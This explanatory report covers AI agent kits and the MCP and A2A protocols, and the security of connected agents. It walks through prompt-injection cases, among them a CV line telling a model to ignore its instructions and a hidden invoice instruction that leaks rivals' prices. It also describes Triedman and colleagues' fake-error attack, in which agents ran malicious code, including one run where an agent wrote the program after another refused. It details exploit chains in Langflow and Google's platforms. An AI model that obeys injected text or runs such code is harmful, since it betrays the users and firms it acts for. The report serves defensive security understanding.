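# Agent development kits and interoperability protocols: security and governance of connected AI agents

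## Agents, development kits and protocols: how the parts fit together

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a task. The model only produces text, and ordinary code around it turns some of that text into actions in a loop. The code sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as a web search or a database query. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to give it. The code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step or produces a final answer. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent that makes a mistake may take a wrong action, such as placing an incorrect order.

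A programmer fixes the order of steps in a conventional program, but an agent's steps depend on what the model reads along the way. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a security layer for agent protocols, points out that as a result, nobody can work out in advance exactly which permissions a task will need.

Few developers write the loop from scratch. An agent development kit, also called an agent framework, is a software library or platform that supplies the loop, memory, connections to tools and ways of coordinating several agents on one job. Examples include Google's Agent Development Kit, Microsoft's Agent Framework, LangGraph and CrewAI. For a long time, a kit's help with coordination did not extend to agents outside it. Caballar and Stryker, in IBM's explainer *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, note that kits such as CrewAI and LangChain coordinate agents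 within their own ecosystems. Smith (2026), in *One Agent, Every Channel*, explains that a customer service agent built for a web chat widget stays in that widget, and that making it available to other agents usually means rebuilding the integration. Microsoft addressed this by putting several kinds of connection, including the two protocols central to this report, into one shared layer of its kit.

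### The connector problem

The first of those protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), came about because David Soria Parra, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, kept having to copy and paste text between a chat application and other programs. In a Stack Overflow interview, *no need for ctrl c when you have mcp* (2026), Soria Parra recalls recognizing this as a case of a classic problem, that of connecting many applications to many sources of data.

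Suppose there are 10 applications and 40 tools, and every application should be able to use every tool. If each pairing needs its own connector, developers must write and maintain 10 × 40 = 400 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool implements its side of the standard once, which makes 10 + 40 = 50 implementations. In general, for M applications and N tools, a standard replaces M × N connectors with M + N implementations. An eleventh application would require 40 more connectors without the standard, but only one more implementation with it. Few applications need all 40 tools, so 400 is an upper limit, but the number of connectors still grows quickly as applications and tools are added.

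A similar problem arises when agents hand work to one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and without a standard each pair may need its own code. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services had this problem when they began deploying multi-agent systems.

The standard saves this work but adds security risks. Someone who writes a connector by hand has at least looked at the tool it connects to. Once any application can attach any tool that follows the standard, users will attach tools that the application's developers have never seen. A weakness in the standard, or in a library that most implementations share, also affects far more systems than a mistake in one of 400 separate connectors.

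### Tools and other agents

MCP is an open standard that lets AI applications find and call external tools and data sources. In MCP's terms, the AI application is the host, the connector inside it is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent find another and delegate a task to it. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its identity, address, skills and accepted authentication methods. Another agent reads the card, then sends the first agent a task. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects agents as peers.

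A more useful test comes from Eon, a cloud data company that runs both protocols. Eon built an assistant out of about twenty specialist agents inside one service, where plain function calls were enough to connect them, but then had to move three specialists outside it. One held production credentials that the assistant should not have. Another kept the definitions of the company's business data and changed on its own schedule. The third was any agent a customer might plug in, whose source code Eon would never see. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's engineers explain that they choose between the protocols by asking who decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, which the caller interprets. An agent behind A2A decides which tables to combine and how to define the quantity in question, then returns a conclusion, so the caller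 has less to check the answer against.

The line between tools and agents is getting less sharp. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that servers can take on long-running jobs, ask the user questions partway through, and supply "skills", written guidance for the model on carrying out multi-step work. Anthropic says its model Claude now works with a server "more like it works with another agent". A server that supplies guidance has more influence over the model than one that only returns data, so the label "tool" is a poor guide to how much trust a connection involves.

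Three other protocols come up often in the literature. IBM's BeeAI project introduced the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025 for messaging between agents in businesses, and it merged into A2A that August. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find each other on the open internet using decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on one central registry. According to *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026), Agora translates natural-language requests into structured protocols and can extend both MCP and A2A. Much less is known about the security of ANP and Agora. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds that studies of them lack rigorous security assessments and experiments under attack.

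### History and adoption

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. In the first working version, the Claude desktop application started each server as a process and exchanged messages with it directly (Willison, 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Support for remote servers and authorisation followed in March 2025, after which an MCP connection could cross the internet to a machine that somebody else controlled.

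Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, in June. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and added cryptographic signatures for agent cards. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version as of November 2026, with 1.1 close to release.

MCP's largest redesign, on 28 July 2026, made it stateless. Until then, a client and a server opened a session, and some servers had to keep information from earlier requests. Now each request includes what the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can respond. Each request also lists its method and tool in a header, so a gateway (an intermediary that checks and records agent traffic) can read them without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026).

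Use has grown fast, although the published figures count different things. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads in 30 days, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. These figures count downloads of the libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers, in five programming languages, and don't measure the number of users. An automated system that reinstalls its libraries every night adds a download each time, while one popular application may serve millions of people from a single copy.

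Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times the January level, but it gives no absolute number, and a single user request often produces several calls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) comes closest to counting users, reporting that millions of people use the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory every day.

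The number of servers is a weak measure too. In early December 2026, the tracking site behind AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 of them. It had install counts for only 24,806, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the installs it measured. A security flaw in one of those ten packages would therefore reach far more systems than a flaw in most of the others.

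The figure usually cited for A2A is the number of endorsements. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts organisations that support the standard, but supporting a standard takes little effort. Rijo's article reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. Still, there are substantial deployments. For example, the phone maker Huawei uses A2A to connect its built-in assistant to the agents inside apps.

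### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Four security terms recur throughout the subject. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that different parties control, or that deserve different degrees of trust, so the receiving side has reason to check what arrives. An access token is a credential that lets its bearer use a service within stated limits for a limited time. In the simplest designs, the service accepts the token from anyone who presents it. The other two, prompt injection and the confused deputy, describe ways an agent with valid tokens can still do harm.

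Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the model will read the hidden line when it scores the CV.

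The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, and the database never interprets the input as a command.

A language model has no equivalent of those two slots. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of a CV all become one long sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from that sequence. Developers can mark where the outside material begins and ends, and can train a model to give priority to the developer's instructions. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training changes how probable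 a response is without ruling any response out. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are less effective, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. This argument applies to the models that today's agents depend on, though a different architecture might avoid the problem.

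David C suggests treating the problem as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in the essay's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what it can do, using ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C also cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

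### A purchasing agent and its trust boundaries

In this report's running example, an employee of a furniture maker tells the company's purchasing agent to reorder last month's hinges if the price has not gone up. The agent reads last month's invoice in the company's archive through an MCP server. It then uses A2A to ask the supplier's agent to confirm an order for the same quantity, with a price and a delivery date. The purchasing agent holds two access tokens, one for reading the archive and one for dealing with the supplier's agent.

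The first trust boundary lies between the employee and the agent. The employee has authority to buy hinges and has passed some of it to the agent in a plain English sentence that leaves much unspecified, such as whether a higher delivery charge counts as a higher price.

Another lies between the agent and the MCP server. An outside firm may have written the server, and the server's descriptions of its tools go straight into the model's input.

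The next boundary is easy to overlook because no network connection marks it. The company owns the archive and the server may be trustworthy, but the invoices inside came from suppliers, or from someone posing as a supplier. Authenticating the server confirms where an invoice was stored but doesn't establish who wrote it.

The last boundary is between the two companies, and both have to guard it. The furniture maker sees only what the supplier's agent returns, not its reasoning or tools, and cannot tell whether that agent has passed part of the job to a third party such as a haulier. The supplier has to decide whether the request really comes from the furniture maker and whether anyone there authorised the purchase. Eon's engineers had a similar problem inside their own system. A2A had no standard place to state which person was asking, so they put the identity into a field meant for something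 else, which worked only because they controlled both ends of the connection.

The model receives the employee's request, the tool descriptions, the invoice and the supplier's reply as one sequence of tokens, with no boundaries between them. Suppose the hinge supplier has added a line to its invoice, in white type on a white background, asking that any reorder include recent invoices from other hinge suppliers "for price matching". If the model complies, the agent fetches those invoices with a valid access token and sends them over an authenticated connection. The supplier then learns its rivals' prices without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

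Willison and Bista's rule would stop this leak. After reading the supplier's text, the agent would keep only the supplier's privileges, which don't include seeing other firms' invoices. But strictly applied, the rule would also stop the agent from buying the hinges, because the supplier has no right to place orders for the furniture maker. To buy them, the company has to allow the order through a process that the invoice cannot influence, such as a fixed check of the quantity and price against what the employee approved, or a second review by the employee before the order is sent.

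## What an agent development kit does and where it fails

A kit mainly runs the loop that turns a model's text into actions. The sketch below shows one run, without error handling. Each comment marks a point where the kit or the developer using it can add a check.

```
run(agent, request, caller):
    verify(caller)               # CHECK: who may start a run?
    context = instructions + tool list + saved memory + request
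                                 # CHECK: only the tools and memory needed?
    repeat at most N times:      # CHECK: limit on steps and cost
        reply = model(context)

        if reply is a final answer:
            return reply         # CHECK: may this text leave the system?

        if reply names another agent:
            hand over context to that agent
                                 # CHECK: is this hand-over allowed?
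        else:
            call = tool and values named in reply
                                 # CHECK: known tool, allowed values, approval
            result = execute(call)
                                 # CHECK: isolation, limited credentials
            context = context + result
                                 # CHECK: mark or filter outside text
    stop and report failure
```

In the hinge example, the kit first assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the archive and ordering tools, anything saved from earlier runs, and the employee's request. The model then proposes a call, such as fetching last month's invoice. The proposal is only text, so the kit can still block it. Ordinary code can reject a call to a tool that is not on the list or an order above a set amount, or it can pause and show the order to the employee. Kits such as LangGraph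 and OpenAI's Agents SDK can require a person's approval for tool calls, but only for the tools the developer selects.

The kit executes the call with the credentials the developer gave it, so narrow credentials limit the damage from a bad call. The kit then adds the result to the model's input, including any instruction hidden in the invoice. Filters cannot reliably remove such instructions, so the check on the next proposed call matters a lot. A rule that orders may go only to approved suppliers works no matter what text led the model to propose the order.

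### How kits coordinate several agents

Suppose the furniture maker splits its purchasing agent into one agent that reads files, another that runs code to analyse price lists, and a third that places orders. The way the kit connects them determines how much harm one can do through another.

Many kits use a supervisor, also called an orchestrator, which is an agent that reads the other agents' reports and picks which one acts next. The file reader cannot call the buyer directly, but its reports affect what the supervisor does, and the supervisor can call every agent.

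With a fixed graph, the developer decides in advance which agent may run after which. If no connection leads from the file reader to the code runner, the file reader cannot start the code runner. The file reader can still pass false information along the connections that exist.

In a hand-over, one agent transfers the conversation and control of the task to another. The new agent receives the text that the previous one read, but has its own tools. For example, a file may contain a hidden instruction to place an order. The agent that reads the file cannot carry out the instruction if it has no ordering tool, but the instruction becomes dangerous when that agent hands over to one that can place orders.

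Agents can also share one conversation that they all read and add to. If one agent repeats an injected sentence there, the sentence reaches all the others at once.

Kits often mix these patterns. In the systems examined in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), every agent could see part of the others' history of actions. The paper distinguishes the content that agents produce from the information that coordinates them, such as progress reports and error messages. A developer may distrust a downloaded document but still let an error message determine the next step.

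### Hijacking the coordination

Triedman and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. A user asks the system to read a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to see its contents. The file reader reports this as an error. As it would after a real error, the supervisor looks for another way to finish the job, and it tells the code runner to run the file, which contains the attacker's program. The file reader acts as a confused deputy, because the attacker's words reach the supervisor as a report from a trusted agent.

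The experiments covered three open-source kits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the malicious file. The researchers combined three styles of fake error with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, for 60 runs per pairing of coordinator and model. The program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, so the researchers altered the code runner to record any attempt to run it and then stop. The table shows how often the attack reached that point.

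| Kit and coordinator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, supervisor with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, supervisor without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order of turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

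The paper also gives an average for each coordinator, from 45% to 64%. Averaging the paper's per-model figures mostly gives higher results, from about 49% to 77%, so the per-model figures are safer to use.

When a user asked directly for the same kind of malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but it ran the program in 58% to 90% of attempts inside the hijacked systems. The contrast was weaker for the Gemini models, which never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time.

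One agent's refusal did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file reader then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code runner ran it.

AutoGen's fixed order of turns gave no protection either, probably because the code runner got a turn in every round, whatever the other agents had added to the conversation. A fixed graph should help more if it separates the code runner from agents that read outside material.

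The success rates also depended on how the attack arrived. Attacks on MetaGPT succeeded 45% of the time on average when they came through a web page, but only 3% when they came through a file already on the computer. Attacks on AutoGen's systems had average success rates between 27% and 36% even when the page held only a screenshot of the attack text.

The fake error is a form of prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues argue that this is a new kind of attack because three prompt injection templates from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time against the same systems. The comparison shows that a plausible error message worked far better than those templates, but not that these systems resist prompt injection in general.

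All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The design weakness, a supervisor that retries after an error and can use a code runner, depends less on the particular model. Injected text can also lead to running code with only one agent, as Microsoft's researchers demonstrated in Semantic Kernel, another kit (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Langflow and automatic login

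If an agent development kit gives anyone access, an attacker does not need to mislead a model. Langflow is an open-source kit for building agents and workflows, called flows, from ready-made components and custom Python code. On 28 October 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed four flaws in the kit. Attackers could exploit two of them without an account, and both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

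The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes two flaws in Langflow. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code on the server. Both affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only fix is to upgrade to version 1.13.0.

Langflow's automatic login setting made matters worse. When it is on, Langflow signs in every visitor as a superuser, the account with the most privileges, without asking for a password, so the check on the caller in the loop above always succeeds. This is convenient on a developer's own laptop but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. The setting was on by default in version 1.12.8, despite a note in the code that it "should only be used in development environments".

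IBM describes the code-running flaw as exploitable through "model context protocol tool enumeration", meaning a request for the list of tools a server offers. Langflow answers such requests because it can offer its flows as MCP tools. Getting from that list to running code takes further steps. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, suggests that automatic login gives the attacker a superuser session, which the attacker uses to create a flow containing code, and Langflow then runs it. This fits what a superuser can do, but part of it is Trent's inference. The public module for Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, only connects without credentials and lists the tools.

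IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable, so operators who had already turned it off still had good reason to upgrade.

The same setting had caused a security problem before. An earlier IBM bulletin, *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*, describes how anyone who could reach a server could get a superuser token that lasted 365 days. On 2 July, IBM (2026) disclosed that an attacker could take control of a default installation by combining such a token with a function that was meant to validate code but actually ran it.

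Langflow's MCP projects also required no authentication by default, and in some configurations the server treated anonymous callers as the superuser. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* attributes this to an incomplete earlier fix. IBM describes one of the October flaws as an incomplete fix for automatic login. Developers had been blocking individual attack routes, but they left automatic login, which made those routes possible, on by default until version 1.13.0.

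Attackers look for Langflow servers. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run Python code. By 30 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six Langflow flaws in its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities, but neither of the two critical ones from October was among them. An attacker who breaks into a server can also reach other systems, because Langflow often stores the keys to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, recommends that anyone whose server was open to the internet treat the stored keys for model providers and databases as stolen and replace them.

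### Excess authority on Google's platforms

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building chatbots and voice agents. Developers can add Python code, in what are called Code Blocks, to an agent's conversation flow. Google ran the Code Blocks of all agents in a customer's project in one shared environment. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) shows how someone with permission to edit one agent could use that shared environment to take over the project's other agents.

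A file in the environment ran every Code Block, and any Code Block could overwrite it. An attacker could add a Code Block to one agent and use it to replace the shared file with an altered version, which then ran whenever any agent in the project used a Code Block. The altered file could copy conversations to an outside server or make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so that the agent looked normal in Google's console. Google's logs did not record the change to the shared file.

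The attack relied on the permission and did not involve misleading a model. Anyone with permission to edit a chatbot's script could also run code next to every other agent that used the feature. An organisation might reasonably give that permission to someone who writes replies for one customer service agent, without realising that the person could then run code next to the agent handling payments.

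The attacker did need that permission, so the realistic threat was a malicious insider or someone with a stolen developer account, as The Hacker News points out. Varonis reported the problem in November 2025, and Google fully fixed it in June 2026. Neither company knows of a real attack that used it.

Another Google product, the agent hosting service Agent Engine, gave agents too much access from the start. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used it to deploy an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The agent ran under an identity that Google had created and given permissions by default. *Double Agents* reports that this identity could read everything the project kept in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. If the furniture maker deployed its purchasing agent this way and kept payroll files in the same project, the agent could read those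 as well as the invoices.

Unit 42 extracted the identity's credentials by putting a malicious tool in its own agent. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker would gain from controlling the agent, but not how an outsider would get in. One way might be to persuade a developer to deploy a ready-made agent containing such a tool. The credentials' scopes, which limit the services they can be used for, were broad and included Gmail and Google Drive. The agent still could not read mail or documents there because Google had not granted the further permissions required.

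### How far safe defaults can protect developers

The responses to three of these problems leave a developer who never touches the settings in very different positions.

| Product | Unsafe starting point | Response | Result for a developer who changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX | Agents in a project shared an environment that any Code Block could alter | Google repaired the environment | The repair applies automatically |
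| Langflow | Every visitor became a superuser | Automatic login is off by default from 1.13.0 | New installations require a password, but old ones need an upgrade |
| Google's kit on Agent Engine | The agent's identity could read all the project's stored files | Google explained the permissions in its documentation and recommended a custom identity | The developer still has to create and restrict that identity |

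Google could fix Dialogflow for everyone because it runs the environment itself. Langflow's users run their own servers, so they get a safer default only when they upgrade. Before upgrading, anyone who relied on automatic login has to set up their existing account for password sign-in, or they may be locked out.

A safe setting also does not protect operators if the software ignores it. IBM disclosed that Langflow applied built-in superuser credentials at startup even when operators had chosen different ones, which left those operators exposed.

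Restrictions on code have failed in a similar way. Langflow's Python component had a list of permitted modules, by default only the math module. But Python adds all its built-in functions unless a program explicitly removes them, which Langflow had not done. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that these functions let code get around the list and run commands on the server. Because automatic login was on by default, an attacker did not need an account.

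Another of Langflow's lists named code-running components that public flows could not use. In July IBM (2026) reported that the list left out several components that run code. A list of forbidden components goes out of date each time developers add a component that can run code. A list of permitted components is safer, because a new component stays blocked until someone approves it.

Fixing one default can also make other flaws matter more. IBM describes a fault in Langflow's memory component that let one user read another's chat history if their sessions had the same identifier. The fault affected only servers with several users and automatic login turned off. With automatic login on, everyone was already a superuser, so there was little separation between users to break. Once operators turn automatic login off, they depend on Langflow to keep users apart, which the memory component had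 not done reliably.

A kit can require authentication and block file access by default, so that the developer has to allow what the task needs. The purchasing agent would start with no access to the archive, and the developer would grant it access to the invoice folder. Setup would take longer, but forgetting a setting would cause an error instead of exposing data.

This approach is less effective against the attack that Triedman and colleagues tested, because the user wants the system to read files and run code. A kit can protect the rest of the computer by running the code in an isolated container by default, but the files the agent is working on still have to be inside the container. To measure that remaining risk, Triedman and colleagues tried to make CrewAI collect a user's personal details and send them to an attacker. With GPT-4o throughout, the attack succeeded in 37% of runs when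 it came from a local file and 27% when it came from a web page. Blocking all outgoing connections would stop this kind of theft, but the purchasing agent has to contact its supplier. The developer therefore has to specify which destinations the agent may contact and what it may send to each.

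## How an agent reaches tools through the Model Context Protocol

The purchasing agent needs last month's hinge invoice, which the furniture maker keeps in an archive behind an MCP server. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the lookup takes two message exchanges, or three if the client first checks what the server supports. The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a format in which each request contains a method, its parameters and an ID, and the response repeats the ID.

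A client can start with a `server/discover` request, which the Model Context Protocol requires every server to support. The reply lists the server's protocol versions and features, and may include plain-language instructions for using the server. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) suggests that a client could add these instructions to the model's system prompt. A server can therefore put text in the model's input before the model has called any tool.

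Next, the client sends `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and an input schema, which defines the values the tool accepts. Here the list includes `get_invoice`, which takes a supplier and a month. The host adds the list to the model's input, the model chooses `get_invoice` and supplies the two values, and the client sends this request (the access token, left out here, would go in another header):

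```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_invoice

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "Hinge Works", "month": "2026-11" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
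      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "PurchasingAgent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line sends the request to `/mcp`, the one address where this server receives MCP messages. The `Accept` header means the client can handle a single reply or a stream of updates. The three headers below it repeat the version, method and tool name from the body. The values the model chose are in `arguments`.

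The `_meta` part describes the client. `elicitation` means the client can pass a server's questions on to the user. The client and server each choose the name they send. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against using either name for security decisions, because anyone can call a server "Company Archive".

The server returns the invoice as text, structured data or both, and the client passes the result to the model. If the lookup fails, for example because the model asked for a month in the future, the server marks the result as an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends passing such errors to the model so it can correct the values and try again. Retrying makes agents more reliable, but the fake error messages that Triedman and colleagues planted worked because the systems they tested retried in the same way.

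### Tools, resources and prompts

Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompts. A resource is data that the host can read from an address, such as a file path. A prompt is a message template that the user usually selects. The archive could offer the November invoice as a resource instead of through `get_invoice`. The model decides when to call a tool, but the host's code or the user usually decides when to read a resource. Either way, the invoice's text ends up in the model's input.

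Servers can also send requests to the client. They can request input from the user (elicitation), a response from the client's model (sampling), or a list of folders to work in (roots). The July revision deprecated sampling and roots, though both will keep working for at least a year. Roots never prevented a server from opening other folders, which always required operating system permissions or a sandbox. Backslash Security, a security company, still considers their deprecation a loss of protection, because limiting file access now depends on developers.

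### Local processes and HTTP

With the local transport, the host starts the server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels a program uses to read and write text. The server opens no network port, so other machines cannot connect to it. It takes its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts. Because the host runs a command to start the server, an attacker who can influence that command poses a separate risk.

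With the HTTP transport, the server runs independently, often on someone else's machine, and can handle many clients. Each request is a separate HTTP message, and the server answers with either a single reply or a stream that can include progress reports before the final result.

Some HTTP servers run on the user's own laptop, where a malicious web page may try to reach them through DNS rebinding. The attacker changes the page's domain name to point to the laptop, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which shows what site a request came from. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

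### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Before July 2026, a client had to begin with a handshake to agree with the server on a protocol version and the features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. If the archive ran on three machines, either all three had to share a store of sessions, or each request had to go to the machine that stored its session. If that machine failed, the client had to start again.

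Hefner and Roth considered making the handshake optional but rejected the idea because developers would have had to build and test two ways of doing everything.

Applications also handled sessions differently. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session for as long as the application was open. A server that tied a shopping cart to the session could lose the cart between two calls, or share it among unrelated conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this sharing as a security risk because instructions from one conversation could influence another.

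Another reason was caching. A server could change its list of tools during a session, so a client could not safely reuse a list from an earlier session. A host with 20 subagents and five servers might have to fetch 100 lists, one per server for each subagent. A server's list can no longer depend on the connection, so the host needs to fetch only five.

The change affected few existing servers. Alexander's proposal includes a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server projects, which a language model sorted into categories. Of these, 90% did not use session IDs in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under them, and 0.5% tied authentication data to them.

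### State handles in the model's context

A server that must keep state between calls now uses a state handle, which the protocol treats as ordinary text. For example, an ordering server's `create_order` tool might return the handle `ord_k93x`, which the model then includes in its calls to `add_item` and `submit_order`.

This gives agents more flexibility than a session did. Several subagents can work on the same draft order while each uses its own browser. The handle is also part of the conversation, so a user can reopen the conversation the next day and continue with the order.

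But the handle can end up in chat logs and in the instructions given to subagents, where session IDs did not normally appear. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that anyone who can read or insert a handle can exploit it, and that prompt injection makes both possible. Alexander had anticipated this objection and called the risk "a change in exposure surface, not a new class of vulnerability", because session IDs already worked as credentials in practice.

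A flaw in MCP's official Python library supports Alexander on this point. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, the library matched requests to sessions by ID alone, without checking that they came from the user who opened the session. Anyone who learned the ID could send messages into that session. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.27.2 as the fix. HTTP servers that ran without sessions were not affected.

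The maintainers advise that servers treat a handle as a name and check on every call whether the caller may use it. If the ordering server does this, a rival who copies `ord_k93x` from a chat log gets an error. A server without authentication cannot make this check, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends that such servers generate handles too random to guess and let them expire.

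The check on the caller does not stop an attacker from making the agent use the wrong handle. Suppose the employee has two draft orders, one for 200 hinges and one for 5,000 that is awaiting a manager's decision. An instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the model to submit the larger order, and the server would accept the call because the employee owns both drafts. If each draft were tied to its own session, the model could not switch drafts just by changing the handle. The server could prevent the mistake by refusing to submit any draft without a recorded approval.

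### Routing headers

The headers let a gateway apply a rule such as "this agent may call `get_invoice` but not `delete_invoice`" without reading the body. But an attacker could put `get_invoice` in the header and `delete_invoice` in the body, so the gateway would approve the first and the server would run the second. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request if the header and body don't match.

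Earlier versions of the protocol had no such rule, so an attacker might avoid it by labeling a request with an older version. The specification recommends that gateways that enforce rules based on these headers reject requests with an old version number or none.

The standard headers also leave out the arguments, so a gateway that reads only these headers can allow calls to `get_invoice` but cannot limit them to one supplier. A server can have the client copy selected arguments into extra headers. Any intermediary can read those headers, so they should not contain passwords or personal data.

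### Shared caches

Tool lists and resources now come with two cache hints. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the result as fresh. `cacheScope` is "private" if the result is tied to one user's authorisation, or "public" if a cache may give it to anyone.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that a cache may share a result marked public even if the server required a login to produce it. Suppose the archive offers invoices as resources and its developer marks them public by mistake. A gateway could then store an invoice that a finance manager had opened and give it to an employee with no right to see it. The archive could not refuse, because the employee's request would never reach it. The caching hints do not apply to tool calls, so `get_invoice` results do not carry this risk. Marking a tool list public by mistake is less serious, since the server can still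 refuse calls to the tools on it.

The Python library has safe defaults, which Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* gives as zero milliseconds and "private". But a correct label does not help if the cache mixes users' data. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript library warns that a shared store can give one user's private data to another unless the developer sets up a separate partition for each user.

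### Questions and retries

Suppose an employee asks for November's hinge invoice and the archive has two, so the employee has to choose one. Under the old design, the server could send the client its own request while the original call stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* ends that practice. The server now closes the call by replying with the result type `input_required` and its question. The reply can also include a string called `requestState`, in which the server stores whatever it needs to continue. The client gets an answer and sends the original request again with a new ID, the answer and that string, so any copy of the server can finish the job.

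Users benefit because a server can question them only in response to something they or their agent started. Companies whose servers already ran without sessions can also ask for confirmation more easily. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog's announcement, the database company Supabase plans to ask for confirmation before running queries that would delete data. However, the answer does not prove that a person approved, because the client may gather it from "the user or other sources", which could include the model.

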